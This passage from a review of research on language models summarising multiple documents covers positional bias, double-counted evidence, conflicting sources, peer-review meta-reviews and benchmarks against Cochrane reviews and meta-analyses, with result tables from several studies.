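Most of the errors were bullets that restated the topic, repeated an earlier point or strayed to another subtopic. Only about 7 of the 218 errors were fabrications, so "75% hallucinated" does not mean that three quarters of the content was invented.

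But the low fabrication rate makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The "distorted a detail" column includes bullets that turn one person's opinion into a general claim, or apply a statement about banks and government agencies to a single bank. Turning an opinion into a general claim is unfaithful by the definition used here, and is close to the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of medical papers. About 12 of GPT-4o's 55 errors were such distortions.

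The hand-check also explains why the rate rose when the models had to report only shared points. In the news summaries, between 59% and 67% of all errors in that condition were points that the two documents didn't share. Many of these points may have been accurate about one document. An equivalent error in a summary of the light therapy trials would be "Trials show fewer mistakes at work" when only one trial measured mistakes.

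### Asking about something the sources don't cover

Belem and colleagues also altered 250 of their examples to ask for a summary of a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did best, correctly declining in 71% of the news cases. The models generally declined less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations, though Llama's rate fell by less than 8 percentage points. This is probably because longer inputs contain more material that seems related to the topic.

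These percentages count every summary a model wrote, including any that reported accurate facts about a neighbouring subtopic, so they aren't rates of invention. Even an accurate summary of the wrong subtopic would be risky in medicine. If a doctor asks what the light therapy trials found about headaches, and none of them recorded headaches, a paragraph on sleep could lead the doctor to think the researchers looked for side effects and found none worth mentioning. The test used 2024 models and artificial documents, and a newer model might decline more reliably.

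### Sources in the middle

A document's position in the input can affect how accurately a model summarises it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and open models from the Llama and Mixtral families. They scored each summary sentence against every document with MiniCheck, the small claim-checking model described earlier, and attributed the sentence to the document that supported it best. Sentences attributed to documents in the middle tended to score lower than those attributed to the first or last. This U-shaped pattern appeared in most models on both news and scientific text.

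This pattern could arise because the middle documents were harder to summarise, so Wan and colleagues also changed the order. They ranked the documents by similarity to the reference summary and placed the most similar one first, in the middle or last. The table shows GPT-4o's faithfulness scores.

| Sources | Original order | Key document first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-XScience abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
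| Multi-News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sections of PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sections of preprints | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay, 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Scores on Multi-XScience, the only collection here that combines several scientific papers, were clearly lower when the key abstract was in the middle. Scores on sections of single papers were a point or two higher when the key section was in the middle. With 100 documents, scores were far higher when the key document came last than when it came first.

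The abstracts in Multi-XScience were originally in random order, so if only the key document's position mattered, the original order should score between the best and worst of the other three orders. Instead, it scored higher than all three. Either the order of the remaining abstracts also matters, or scores based on 100 examples are too noisy for a gap of a few points to mean much. MiniCheck also doesn't count a correct sentence as supported if the evidence is split between two abstracts, so the scores don't show whether order affects synthesis.

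Wan and colleagues then added documents one at a time. On the sections of scientific papers, faithfulness fell as the input grew and later recovered, while on Multi-News it rose steadily for most models. So the number of sources had no consistent effect on faithfulness, which agrees with the nearly flat hallucination rates that Belem and colleagues found.

Source order can also affect the model that judges the summaries. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate existing summaries, reordering the source documents changed its agreement with human labels by up to 7.8 points. If the judge sees the sources in the same order as the summariser did, an experimenter could therefore mistake the judge's bias for the summariser's. Checking the summary against each document separately avoids this problem, but claims that draw on several papers are then hard to check again.

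### Whether newer models still do this

The closest replication on a 2025 model uses news articles. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three articles about abortion, with one article in each set supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly.

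Summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The difference in BERTScore was 0.02 to 0.04, and position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation. Ma found no significant effect on SummaC, which measures entailment. Order might have changed the emphasis without making the summaries less accurate, but SummaC is poorly suited to detecting a difference here because Ma compared each summary with one article at a time. A fair summary of three opposed articles must include a good deal that any given one doesn't support.

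Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on finding a single fact. They gave each model 20 documents and a question that only one document answered, and moved that document to five positions. For English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. They cite an earlier finding that the gap for GPT-3.5 was more than 20 points. Most models still did slightly worse when the document was in the middle, but letting the DeepSeek models reason before answering made their results vary less between positions.

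This is good evidence that large models no longer overlook a document just because of its position. It is weaker evidence about summarising trials, because the other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset and the model only had to pick out the one on the right subject. When a model summarises ten trials of one drug, all ten are relevant and it has to use every one. It could find any single result on request and still give the first trial too much weight in its conclusion.

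Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, come closer to that problem. They gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular cancer cell line, followed by up to 16 real experimental results on related drugs, genes or cells. After each result, the model gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from an experiment the model didn't see.

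The effect of a single result is the change it causes in the log odds:

*w* = ln[*p*ₖ / (1 − *p*ₖ)] − ln[*p*ₖ₋₁ / (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁)]

Here *p*ₖ is the model's probability after *k* results. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four. If hypotheses with that increase are true only often enough to justify doubling the odds, the model overreacted and should have moved to about 67%.

Igoe and colleagues found that models overreacted to individual results and that the order of the results affected the probabilities they gave. The two leading models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated a true hypothesis as more likely than a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that, on the usual score for forecasts, they did not do significantly better than always answering 50%. The models also gave too little weight to results from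 different drugs that work in the same way.

A model that states a poor probability might still write a balanced summary. But a model that overreacts to each result is likely to have trouble with several conflicting trials. The study is also one of the few to test models from late 2026 on real scientific data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The number of documents can mislead a model when several report the same evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with web pages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini 2.5 model. For each question, Naphade gave the model either different documents that opposed its initial answer or paraphrases of a single opposing document.

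| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Every model changed its answer more often when it saw paraphrases of one argument than when it saw independent documents, even though independent support should be more persuasive. Naphade concludes that models follow simple heuristics instead of weighing evidence. However, when a model did change its answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 independent documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Independent documents were therefore more persuasive at first, and paraphrases overtook them only as more were added.

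Duplicate evidence in medicine is harder to spot because the articles themselves differ. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle two papers from one clinical trial. In one case, they gave the model the claim that erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, along with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

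When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which of the two papers came from an independent study, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when they gave it the later STRIVE paper in separate conversations and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked STRIVE as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The results were the same for the other two drug treatments in the original test, one for asthma and one for kidney disease. Some smaller models showed the same gap between their direct answers and their overall assessments.

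The repeated attempts used identical inputs, so this is evidence about three sets of papers rather than 15 or 30 cases. GPT-5.5 may also have interpreted "independent" as meaning a separate analysis, which would make the error partly one of wording. In two further sets of papers, it made the mistake in four of five attempts. An instruction to group papers by trial eliminated the mistake, which suggests the model could group them but didn't do so unprompted.

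Krishna and colleagues measured how the model labelled the evidence, not how it summarised it. If the model makes the same mistake when summarising, the summary would get the direction right but overstate the certainty, as when trial 3 counted twice in the heart-attack example. A checker that compares claims with individual papers would not detect this error.

### Errors late in a long summary

Position in the output also matters. Belem and colleagues found that bullets near the end of a summary were less likely to match a correct point than earlier ones, whatever the number of sources. The first two or three bullets were an exception, because models often opened with a general remark. Some models also ended with a "takeaway" that matched none of the correct points.

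Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied this more closely in summaries of single long documents. They asked for summaries up to 30% as long as the source, split each one into five equal parts and checked the atomic claims in each part with an NLI model. These are the scores for two of the models on Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens:

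| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored between 3 and 12 points below the average of the other four fifths, depending on the length of the article. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end, but Mistral's mostly didn't. On biomedical papers from PubMed, the end of Llama's longest summaries scored below 0.5.

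Yang and colleagues suggest that as the summary grows, a model attends more to its own earlier sentences and less to the source. Llama's attention shifted in this way while Mistral's stayed even, which fits the explanation. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the contrast between them can't establish a cause.

Later sentences may also score lower because models put their conclusions last. The checker has the same weakness as SummaC, so it would mark down a correct conclusion that draws on several parts of the article. Yang and colleagues point out that scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so scores don't always fall as a summary goes on. However, each of those summaries covers a single news story and may not end with a conclusion the way a scientific summary would. Having people read the last few sentences would settle whether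 they contain more errors or more synthesis, which matters because readers of a trial summary often look there for the overall result.

### When order decides which studies the model reads

When an AI system searches for its own sources, their order can affect it before it writes anything. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this on 200 questions from MS^2, with about 16 candidate studies per question. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds. The researchers kept the studies the same but ranked either the supporting or the opposing ones first.

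Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Changing the ranking shifted the average score of the studies the models opened by 0.24. Because this is an absolute difference and the choice of studies was partly random, some of the gap would remain even if ranking had no effect. The limit of four rounds also makes order matter more than it would for a system that reads everything.

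Even so, the result shows a weakness that the other experiments can't detect. A system could faithfully summarise every study it opened and give each the right weight, yet reach a one-sided conclusion because the search results listed one side first. Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction for the average, but it requires a known list of candidate studies. Systematic reviewers compile such a list before they begin synthesis, and a summariser given all of those studies would avoid the problem.

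## Experiments with sources that contradict each other

A model that reads every study still has to handle disagreements between them. This takes four steps: detecting the conflict, matching the statements that clash, drawing a conclusion, and reporting the disagreement. With the altered heart-attack trials, a model has to detect that trials 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, compare heart attacks in one trial with heart attacks in the other rather than with strokes, conclude that the average benefit is uncertain, and report that the trials disagree. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, often by planting falsehoods in the sources.

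### Noticing a conflict

In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title term for a model that receives incompatible evidence but gives a single answer without mentioning the conflict. This differs from hallucination because part of the input supports the answer. A checker that accepts support from any one source would therefore pass the answer.

For *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025), Kurfalı and Östling hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and asked ten models about them. In one example, they asked for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, after each statement had named a different city (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). Across 1,764 arrangements of the statements, the models gave just one of the answers in 83% of cases on average, mentioned more than one in 14%, and declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in 3%.

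Repeating a statement made models much more likely to choose the answer it gave. When the statements were grouped together at the start of the text, stating one of them five times instead of once multiplied the odds that the model chose that answer by 10 for GPT-4.1-nano, 28 for GPT-4o-mini and 138 for Llama 3.3 70B.

However, the ten models were fairly weak. In a pilot test on 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling left these two models out of the main test because they behaved so consistently and the budget was limited, so the averages are weak evidence of how the best models of the time behaved.

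In a follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two conflicting names into collections of news articles, such as two different names for a band's original lead singer. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 answers about short collections and in 13 of 2,400 about long ones. This does not necessarily show that newer models are worse, because the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which leaves a model little room to mention a conflict, and the researchers set reasoning to the lowest level. When they removed that instruction in a smaller test, models reported more of the conflicts but still missed most of them. They cite Lovering and colleagues, who found that leading models caught about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them and allowed to reason first.

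Most of the models also chose a statement in Russian less often than one in Chinese, German, English or Turkish, although they could find the answer when the whole text was in Russian. The language of a source determined the answer in at most about 10% of cases, but this could still affect a review that includes trials published in several languages.

Real scientific papers are harder, even when models are asked to look for contradictions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test on papers about microbes and cancer in which human readers had found 13 internal contradictions. Given the full papers, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found any of these, and they found just one. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, figures and tables, there was only one contradiction that every model missed, about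 which mice a study had used. The models could evidently recognise many contradictions that they failed to find in the full papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also found contradictions that the human readers had missed, so one in 13 understates their ability.

### Matching the statements that clash

Hossain and Karmaker (2026) found the same gap in a much larger study, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*. They assembled 22,558 pairs of texts on the same subject, of which 10,140 are pairs of peer reviews of the same paper and the rest are news and political articles. The task is to copy out every pair of clauses that agree, every pair that conflict, and every clause with no counterpart in the other text. They tested 14 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters.

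For five of the models, they also ran two easier versions of the task. In one, the model received two clauses and judged whether they conflicted. In the other, it received the clauses involved in conflicts and matched them up. The table gives F1 scores for conflicts, as percentages.

| Model | Judging a given pair | Matching given clauses | Searching whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 59 | 45 | 1 |
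| Llama-3.2-3B | 56 | 59 | 8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75 | 47 | 19 |
| Phi-4-14B | 87 | 79 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 75 | 49 |

Gemma-4-31B was the best of the 14 models, but its score fell from 87 to 49 when it had to find the conflicts itself. Scores on the three tasks aren't fully comparable, because guessing can produce a fair score on the first two and almost nothing on the third. An average pair of texts has only about two conflicts, so randomly matching the given clauses would often be right. The three smallest models may have done little better than random matching.

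Conflicting statements are hard to find partly because their wording is less alike than that of agreeing statements. Hossain and Karmaker used a search model to rank the sentences in one text by similarity to a sentence in the other. The corresponding sentence ranked first for 63% of agreements and 37% of conflicts, and in the top five for 92% and 80%.

The strict scoring also lowers the results somewhat. Both clauses have to match the benchmark's wording closely, so a model gets no credit if it identifies the right conflict but quotes too much or too little of a sentence. Such errors would hardly matter in a summary, but they made up 23% of a sample of 300 errors by Gemma on all parts of the task. Only 6% of the sample came from labelling a correctly matched pair with the wrong relation.

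Language models also produced the benchmark's labels. GPT-4.1-mini and a Mistral model proposed conflicts and agreements, and three models voted on each one. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 83% of the conflict labels, and with 80% of those for peer reviews. Labelling errors probably don't explain the low scores, because on 100 pairs of texts that a person had also labelled, Gemma scored 61 against the person's conflict labels and 62 against the automatic ones.

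The choice of texts is a more serious limitation. Hossain and Karmaker discarded pairs with no labelled conflict, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model invents a disagreement between texts that agree, such as the three original heart-attack trials. Their definition of conflict may also be too broad. In one of their examples, a policy "would reduce household costs" according to one text and "could increase costs for some households" according to the other. Both can be true, just as a drug can help most patients and harm a few.

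**Fine-tuning Qwen-3-8B on the benchmark raised its conflict score from 23 to 51**, slightly above Gemma's. With a quarter of the training data, it reached 48. But the training and test labels came from the same process, so the model may partly have learned which clauses the labelling models tend to pick. Leaving peer reviews out of the training data lowered its scores on peer reviews by 5 to 7 points. The benchmark contains no research papers, so the loss on trial abstracts could be larger. It also covers only conflicts between two sentences in two texts, and ten trials would make 45 pairs of texts to compare.

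### Deciding which findings are comparable

A model's expectations can affect how it compares two findings. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this with a puzzle about 12 invented laboratories, some of which had recorded all their results backwards, so that increases appeared as decreases. Each of the 22 experiments had results from two of the laboratories. These results disagreed if exactly one of the two laboratories had recorded backwards, and agreed otherwise. The model had to work out which laboratories' records were backwards.

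Each puzzle had one best answer, which satisfied 23 of 24 constraints, and one runner-up, which satisfied 22. In one version of the reports, the runner-up fitted expected biology better. For example, two laboratories might both report that an immune gene became less active after a treatment that normally activates it. A model can make those reports look plausible by treating both sets of records as backwards. In the neutral version, neither answer fitted expected biology noticeably better. The table shows how many of 48 puzzles each model solved.

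| Form of the evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 43 | 46 |
| Reports, biology neutral | 37 | 38 |
| Reports, biology favours the runner-up | 31 | 13 |
| The same, with a request to formalise the problem | 42 | 21 |
| The same, and told that two laboratories ran each experiment | 41 | 44 |

Claude could solve the logic, but it chose the biologically expected answer in 34 of the 48 puzzles when the reports favoured that answer. Adding one sentence to explain the pairing of the experiments nearly eliminated the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and the difference between its results on the neutral and biased reports could be due to chance (P = 0.21). It had also helped write the descriptions of the experiments, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

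Preferring plausible results can be reasonable in real research. The runner-up agreed with expected biology on 15 to 21 more reports than the best answer did, and many scientists would accept one more faulty comparison for that. But here the prompt allowed for only one faulty comparison, which ruled the runner-up out. The same preference could distort summaries of trials, because a model biased towards the conclusion that a drug works may generate a reason to disregard a trial in which it didn't.

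### Deciding which source to believe

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between a written summary and a series of measurements. They generated 16 readings of an unspecified risk between 0 and 1, and asked the models whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5. The text and the numbers pointed to opposite answers, and only one was right. They tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

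The models followed the more recent source more consistently than the more reliable one. When text and numbers covered different periods, the newer source was always right, and most models chose it. When both covered the same period, the researchers signalled that one was unreliable by either deleting half of the numbers or adding a note that the data behind the text were incomplete or corrupted. Accuracy fell further in this test than in the recency test. However, the reliability cue is less clear than the recency cue, because the eight numbers left after deletion can still show a trend. A model that trusts them isn't necessarily ignoring reliability.

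Preferring the newer source was correct in this experiment because the risk changed from minute to minute. When a model summarises trials, the same preference could lead it to give a small new trial too much weight.

The models also sometimes followed a forecast that contradicted the data. Some prompts included a forecast from an external tool that had supposedly analysed the same data. When a wrong forecast came after the data, several models' accuracy was close to zero. A summariser given both trial data and another program's conclusion could have a similar problem.

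*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired passages of text with short database entries, such as "Roma, filming location, Colonia Roma", and used GPT-4o to create false versions of one or the other. On simple questions, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 90 when the sources agreed, 68 when the text was false and 47 when the database entries were false. Most of the 12 models relied too heavily on the database entries when they answered directly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift them towards the text.

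Nothing in these sources shows which one is wrong, so a model can choose correctly only by recalling the answer from training or by guessing. A faithful summariser would report both versions, but doing so would lower its score on this test.

### Conflicting health information

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used real documents. Its 920 test items cover 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each item has one web page with the correct answer and one with the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

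| Model | No page | Correct page | Wrong page | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 70 | 38 | 60 | 54 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82 | 91 | 61 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80 | 96 | 42 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 98 | 65 | 95 | 81 |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always said "no" would nearly match GPT-4o's score when it was given no page. The low scores when models were given only the wrong page are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the prompt told models to answer from the page, and a model that did so would get those questions wrong.

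The difference between the last two columns is harder to excuse, because GPT-4o had exactly the same information in both. Its accuracy was 13 points lower when the wrong page came first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test on six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B. Reversing the pages changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model. All six did better with the correct page first, averaging 83% accuracy in that order and 71% in the other.

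Earlier pages had more influence in this experiment, whereas later evidence had more influence in the experiment by Carletti and colleagues. One possible reason is that the health question came before the pages, while the risk question came after the evidence. The models and materials also differed, so putting the most important trial first or last isn't a dependable fix.

A model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its sources conflicted. When Han and colleagues added the wrong page to the correct one, average confidence fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points. When they started with only the wrong page and put the correct page before it, four of the six models became more confident, even though the sources now contradicted each other.

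### Planted falsehoods and real disagreement

These experiments differ in where the conflict came from and in what counted as a good answer.

| Study | Origin of the conflict | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurfalı and Östling; Östling and Kurfalı | invented facts inserted into real articles | no single answer |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | inconsistencies within real papers | finding them |
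| Hossain and Karmaker | real differences between reviews or articles | listing both sides |
| Zeevi and colleagues | invented laboratory records, some backwards | the best-supported explanation |
| Carletti and colleagues | generated text and numbers | the true side |
| Zhao and colleagues | machine-written falsehoods | the true side |
| Zhang and colleagues; Han and colleagues | real web pages, one of them wrong | the true side |

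Only the peer reviews in the third study involve scientists who disagree with one another. The health pages are real, but many are closer to misinformation than to research. One includes the claim that vaping is "not something harmful at all". A sound summary should reject that claim, but it should still treat a trial with an unwelcome result as evidence.

When one source is false, the best response is to choose the other, but a correct summary of the altered heart-attack trials uses both trial 1 and trial 2. A model that is very good at rejecting falsehoods might therefore summarise trials badly because it treats the odd one out as false, while one that reports both sides might write a good summary but would do badly on most of the tests that require choosing a source. Scores on those tests, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of how well a model synthesises sources.

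The tests of whether models notice contradictions are limited in a different way, because they use obvious conflicts, such as two names for one capital city. Trials usually disagree through numbers, or through phrases such as "no significant difference" that may not indicate a conflict at all. A model that misses obvious conflicts will probably miss subtle ones too, but noticing obvious conflicts is weak evidence that it will notice subtle ones. The effects of order and repetition are more likely to carry over to scientific text, because neither should change a conclusion, whatever the origin of the conflict.

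### Reporting disagreement between peer reviewers

Researchers can study real disagreement in peer reviews, because conferences often publish them with a meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums them up. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used an LLM to sort reviewers' opinions by subject and label them positive or negative. For 65% of papers, the reviews contained both positive and negative opinions on how much the work advanced its field. The figure was 54% for novelty and 42% for soundness. These figures probably overstate disagreement, because a single reviewer who praised a paper's experiments and criticised its proofs could count as a conflict about soundness.

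According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, LLMs often write diluted compromises when reviewers fundamentally disagree. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes some errors in automatic meta-reviews to conformity and to anchoring, which is relying too much on an initial opinion.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving more weight to well-argued opinions. GPT-4o-mini scored each opinion from 0 to 1 for how specific, rational, justified and plausible it was. If a subject had conflicting opinions, those scoring at least 0.5 got a weight of 1. The others got:

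weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(1 − δ)))

Here δ is how far an opinion falls below the 0.5 threshold, divided by the largest shortfall among opinions on that subject. The weakest opinion has a δ of 1 and a weight of 0.5, while one that barely misses the threshold can have a weight of up to 0.99. The program then multiplies the weight by a score for the whole review and gives the sorted, weighted opinions to the model that writes the meta-review.

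Two people rated the results for 104 papers on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Recognises disagreement | Resolves it well | Supported by the reviews | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated drafting and revision | 2.81 | 2.74 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Detailed prompt | 2.57 | 2.78 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| More detailed prompt | 2.43 | 2.51 | 3.68 | 3.62 |
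| Grouping by positive and negative opinion | 3.64 | 3.08 | 3.79 | 3.65 |
| Weighted opinions | 4.56 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

The first three methods produced coherent meta-reviews that often failed to make the disagreement clear. The two that first sorted opinions into positive and negative conveyed it much better. This fits the finding by Hossain and Karmaker that matching the conflicting statements is the hard part. The raters didn't see a version with sorted but unweighted opinions, so the study can't show how much the weights contributed to the ratings.

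Prompts alone can also make a summary less accurate. The most detailed prompt Liu and colleagues tried with ConflictScore told models to acknowledge conflicting viewpoints and to avoid definitive claims without consistent support from several documents. Such a prompt could discourage models from drawing the correct conclusion about the three original heart-attack trials.

*Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* introduces a better test, which asks models to explain a disagreement as well as mention it. The test has 1,814 questions, with about ten web passages for each. It checks whether a model groups the competing answers, includes all of them and gives the reasons behind them. About 57% of the questions have sources that explicitly contradict each other.

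Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to a minority opinion that identifies an important flaw. A brief remark about a fatal error could score poorly for justification. A summariser of clinical trials would need different weights, with a study's size and soundness counting for more than how well its authors argue.

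## Comparisons with published reviews

Researchers can use a published systematic review as an answer key. They give a system the reviewers' question, and sometimes the same studies, then compare its conclusion with theirs. These tests involve real scientific disagreement instead of planted falsehoods, and they measure whether the system reaches the right overall answer. But reviewers make judgements that other experts might not share, so a system that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

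### Answering questions from Cochrane reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 multiple-choice questions based on findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. One question is whether stroke prevention is higher, lower or the same with an implanted device compared with medical therapy. The reviewers' answer, based on three papers, was "no difference". A model can also answer "uncertain effect", which means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't draw a definite conclusion, or "insufficient data", which means the studies didn't test the comparison or provided too little data on it. The model receives the studies behind each finding, in full if the text is freely available and otherwise as abstracts.

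These questions are fairer to the models than the original Cochrane dataset, because Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if the supplied texts had the relevant numbers for studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. They most often dropped a question because the abstracts omitted an outcome that the reviewers had pooled, or mentioned it without clear statistics. A model trained to write Cochrane conclusions from abstracts would often have lacked the same information.

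The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, chose the reviewers' answer for 62.4% of the questions (interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 did so for about 60%. Random guessing would get 20%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models weren't consistently more accurate, reasoning models didn't necessarily do better, and fine-tuning on medical knowledge lowered accuracy.

Accuracy also tended to fall as the input got longer, though length itself may not be the cause. Longer inputs usually contain more studies, which makes the question harder. When the text was too long for a model, the program supplied it in pieces and had the model revise its answer after each one, and each revision could introduce errors.

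All the models were less likely than the reviewers to treat weak evidence as uncertain, and they were least accurate where the reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence lowest. This is probably partly because reviewers downgrade trials for flaws that an abstract doesn't mention, so a model that read only the abstract would have no reason to choose "uncertain effect".

Accuracy rose with the share of studies that individually supported the reviewers' answer, so the models did worst where they most needed to combine results. In the original heart-attack example, only trial 3 supports the pooled answer on its own, so a model that followed the majority would be wrong. However, Polzak and colleagues measured this agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. If DeepSeek V3 misread the studies, it would record little agreement and would probably also get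 the question wrong in the main test. The trend may therefore partly reflect how hard the individual papers are to read.

### Judging the quality of one paper

Newer models can appraise a single paper about as well as experts when they have a detailed questionnaire to follow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* compares the answers of three experts and four models to the same questions about 24 papers. The papers examine whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The questions cover each paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence and whether it meets particular criteria for a cause of cancer.

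The researchers measured how closely the three experts agreed, then added a model as a fourth rater and measured again. Adding GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change overall agreement, but increased agreement on the multiple-choice questions. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced overall agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular rated the papers more favourably than the experts did.

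The researchers also checked 75 free-text answers from each model against the papers. They found no invented or distorted statements from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. Omissions were far more common, at 64 to 68 per model. Some were harmless differences in focus, but the models also tended to omit comments on whether the sample was large enough, which a reviewer needs to know when studies conflict.

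The comparison with experts isn't very sensitive, because when a model is added to three experts, three of the six pairs of raters are still pairs of experts, which dilutes the effect of the model's unusual answers. It still detected a difference for both Gemini models, so GPT-5's answers were probably close to the experts'. This is a strong result for AI, although it covers only one topic and no model had to combine the papers.

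The result is compatible with the lack of scepticism that models showed on MedEvidence. GPT-5 is newer than the models in that test, and the questionnaire made it consider each paper's reliability before judging the evidence. A model may identify a weak study when asked but still give it too much weight in a conclusion. Yun and colleagues similarly found that models recognised spin but were still influenced by it.

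### Doing most of a meta-analysis

*Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaSyn, a benchmark that covers more of a reviewer's work. Its current version has 422 published meta-analyses, 86 of them reserved for testing. In the main test, a system receives the research question and the reviewers' inclusion criteria and search dates. It must search a collection of PubMed articles, list the studies that qualify and write a short report with a conclusion.

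The simplest systems put 200 search results into a single prompt. ProtoMA instead follows the steps of a review and screens the results in batches. GPT-Researcher and OpenDR are "deep research" systems that run several smaller searches. The table shows the average number of studies each system listed and the share of the reviewers' studies that it included.

| System | Studies listed | Share of the reviewers' studies |
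|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single prompt | 12.6 | 51% |
| GLM-5.1, single prompt | 12.0 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, single prompt | 10.2 | 48% |
| ProtoMA | 9.3 | 39% |
| GPT-Researcher | 5.5 | 30% |
| OpenDR | 4.5 | 27% |

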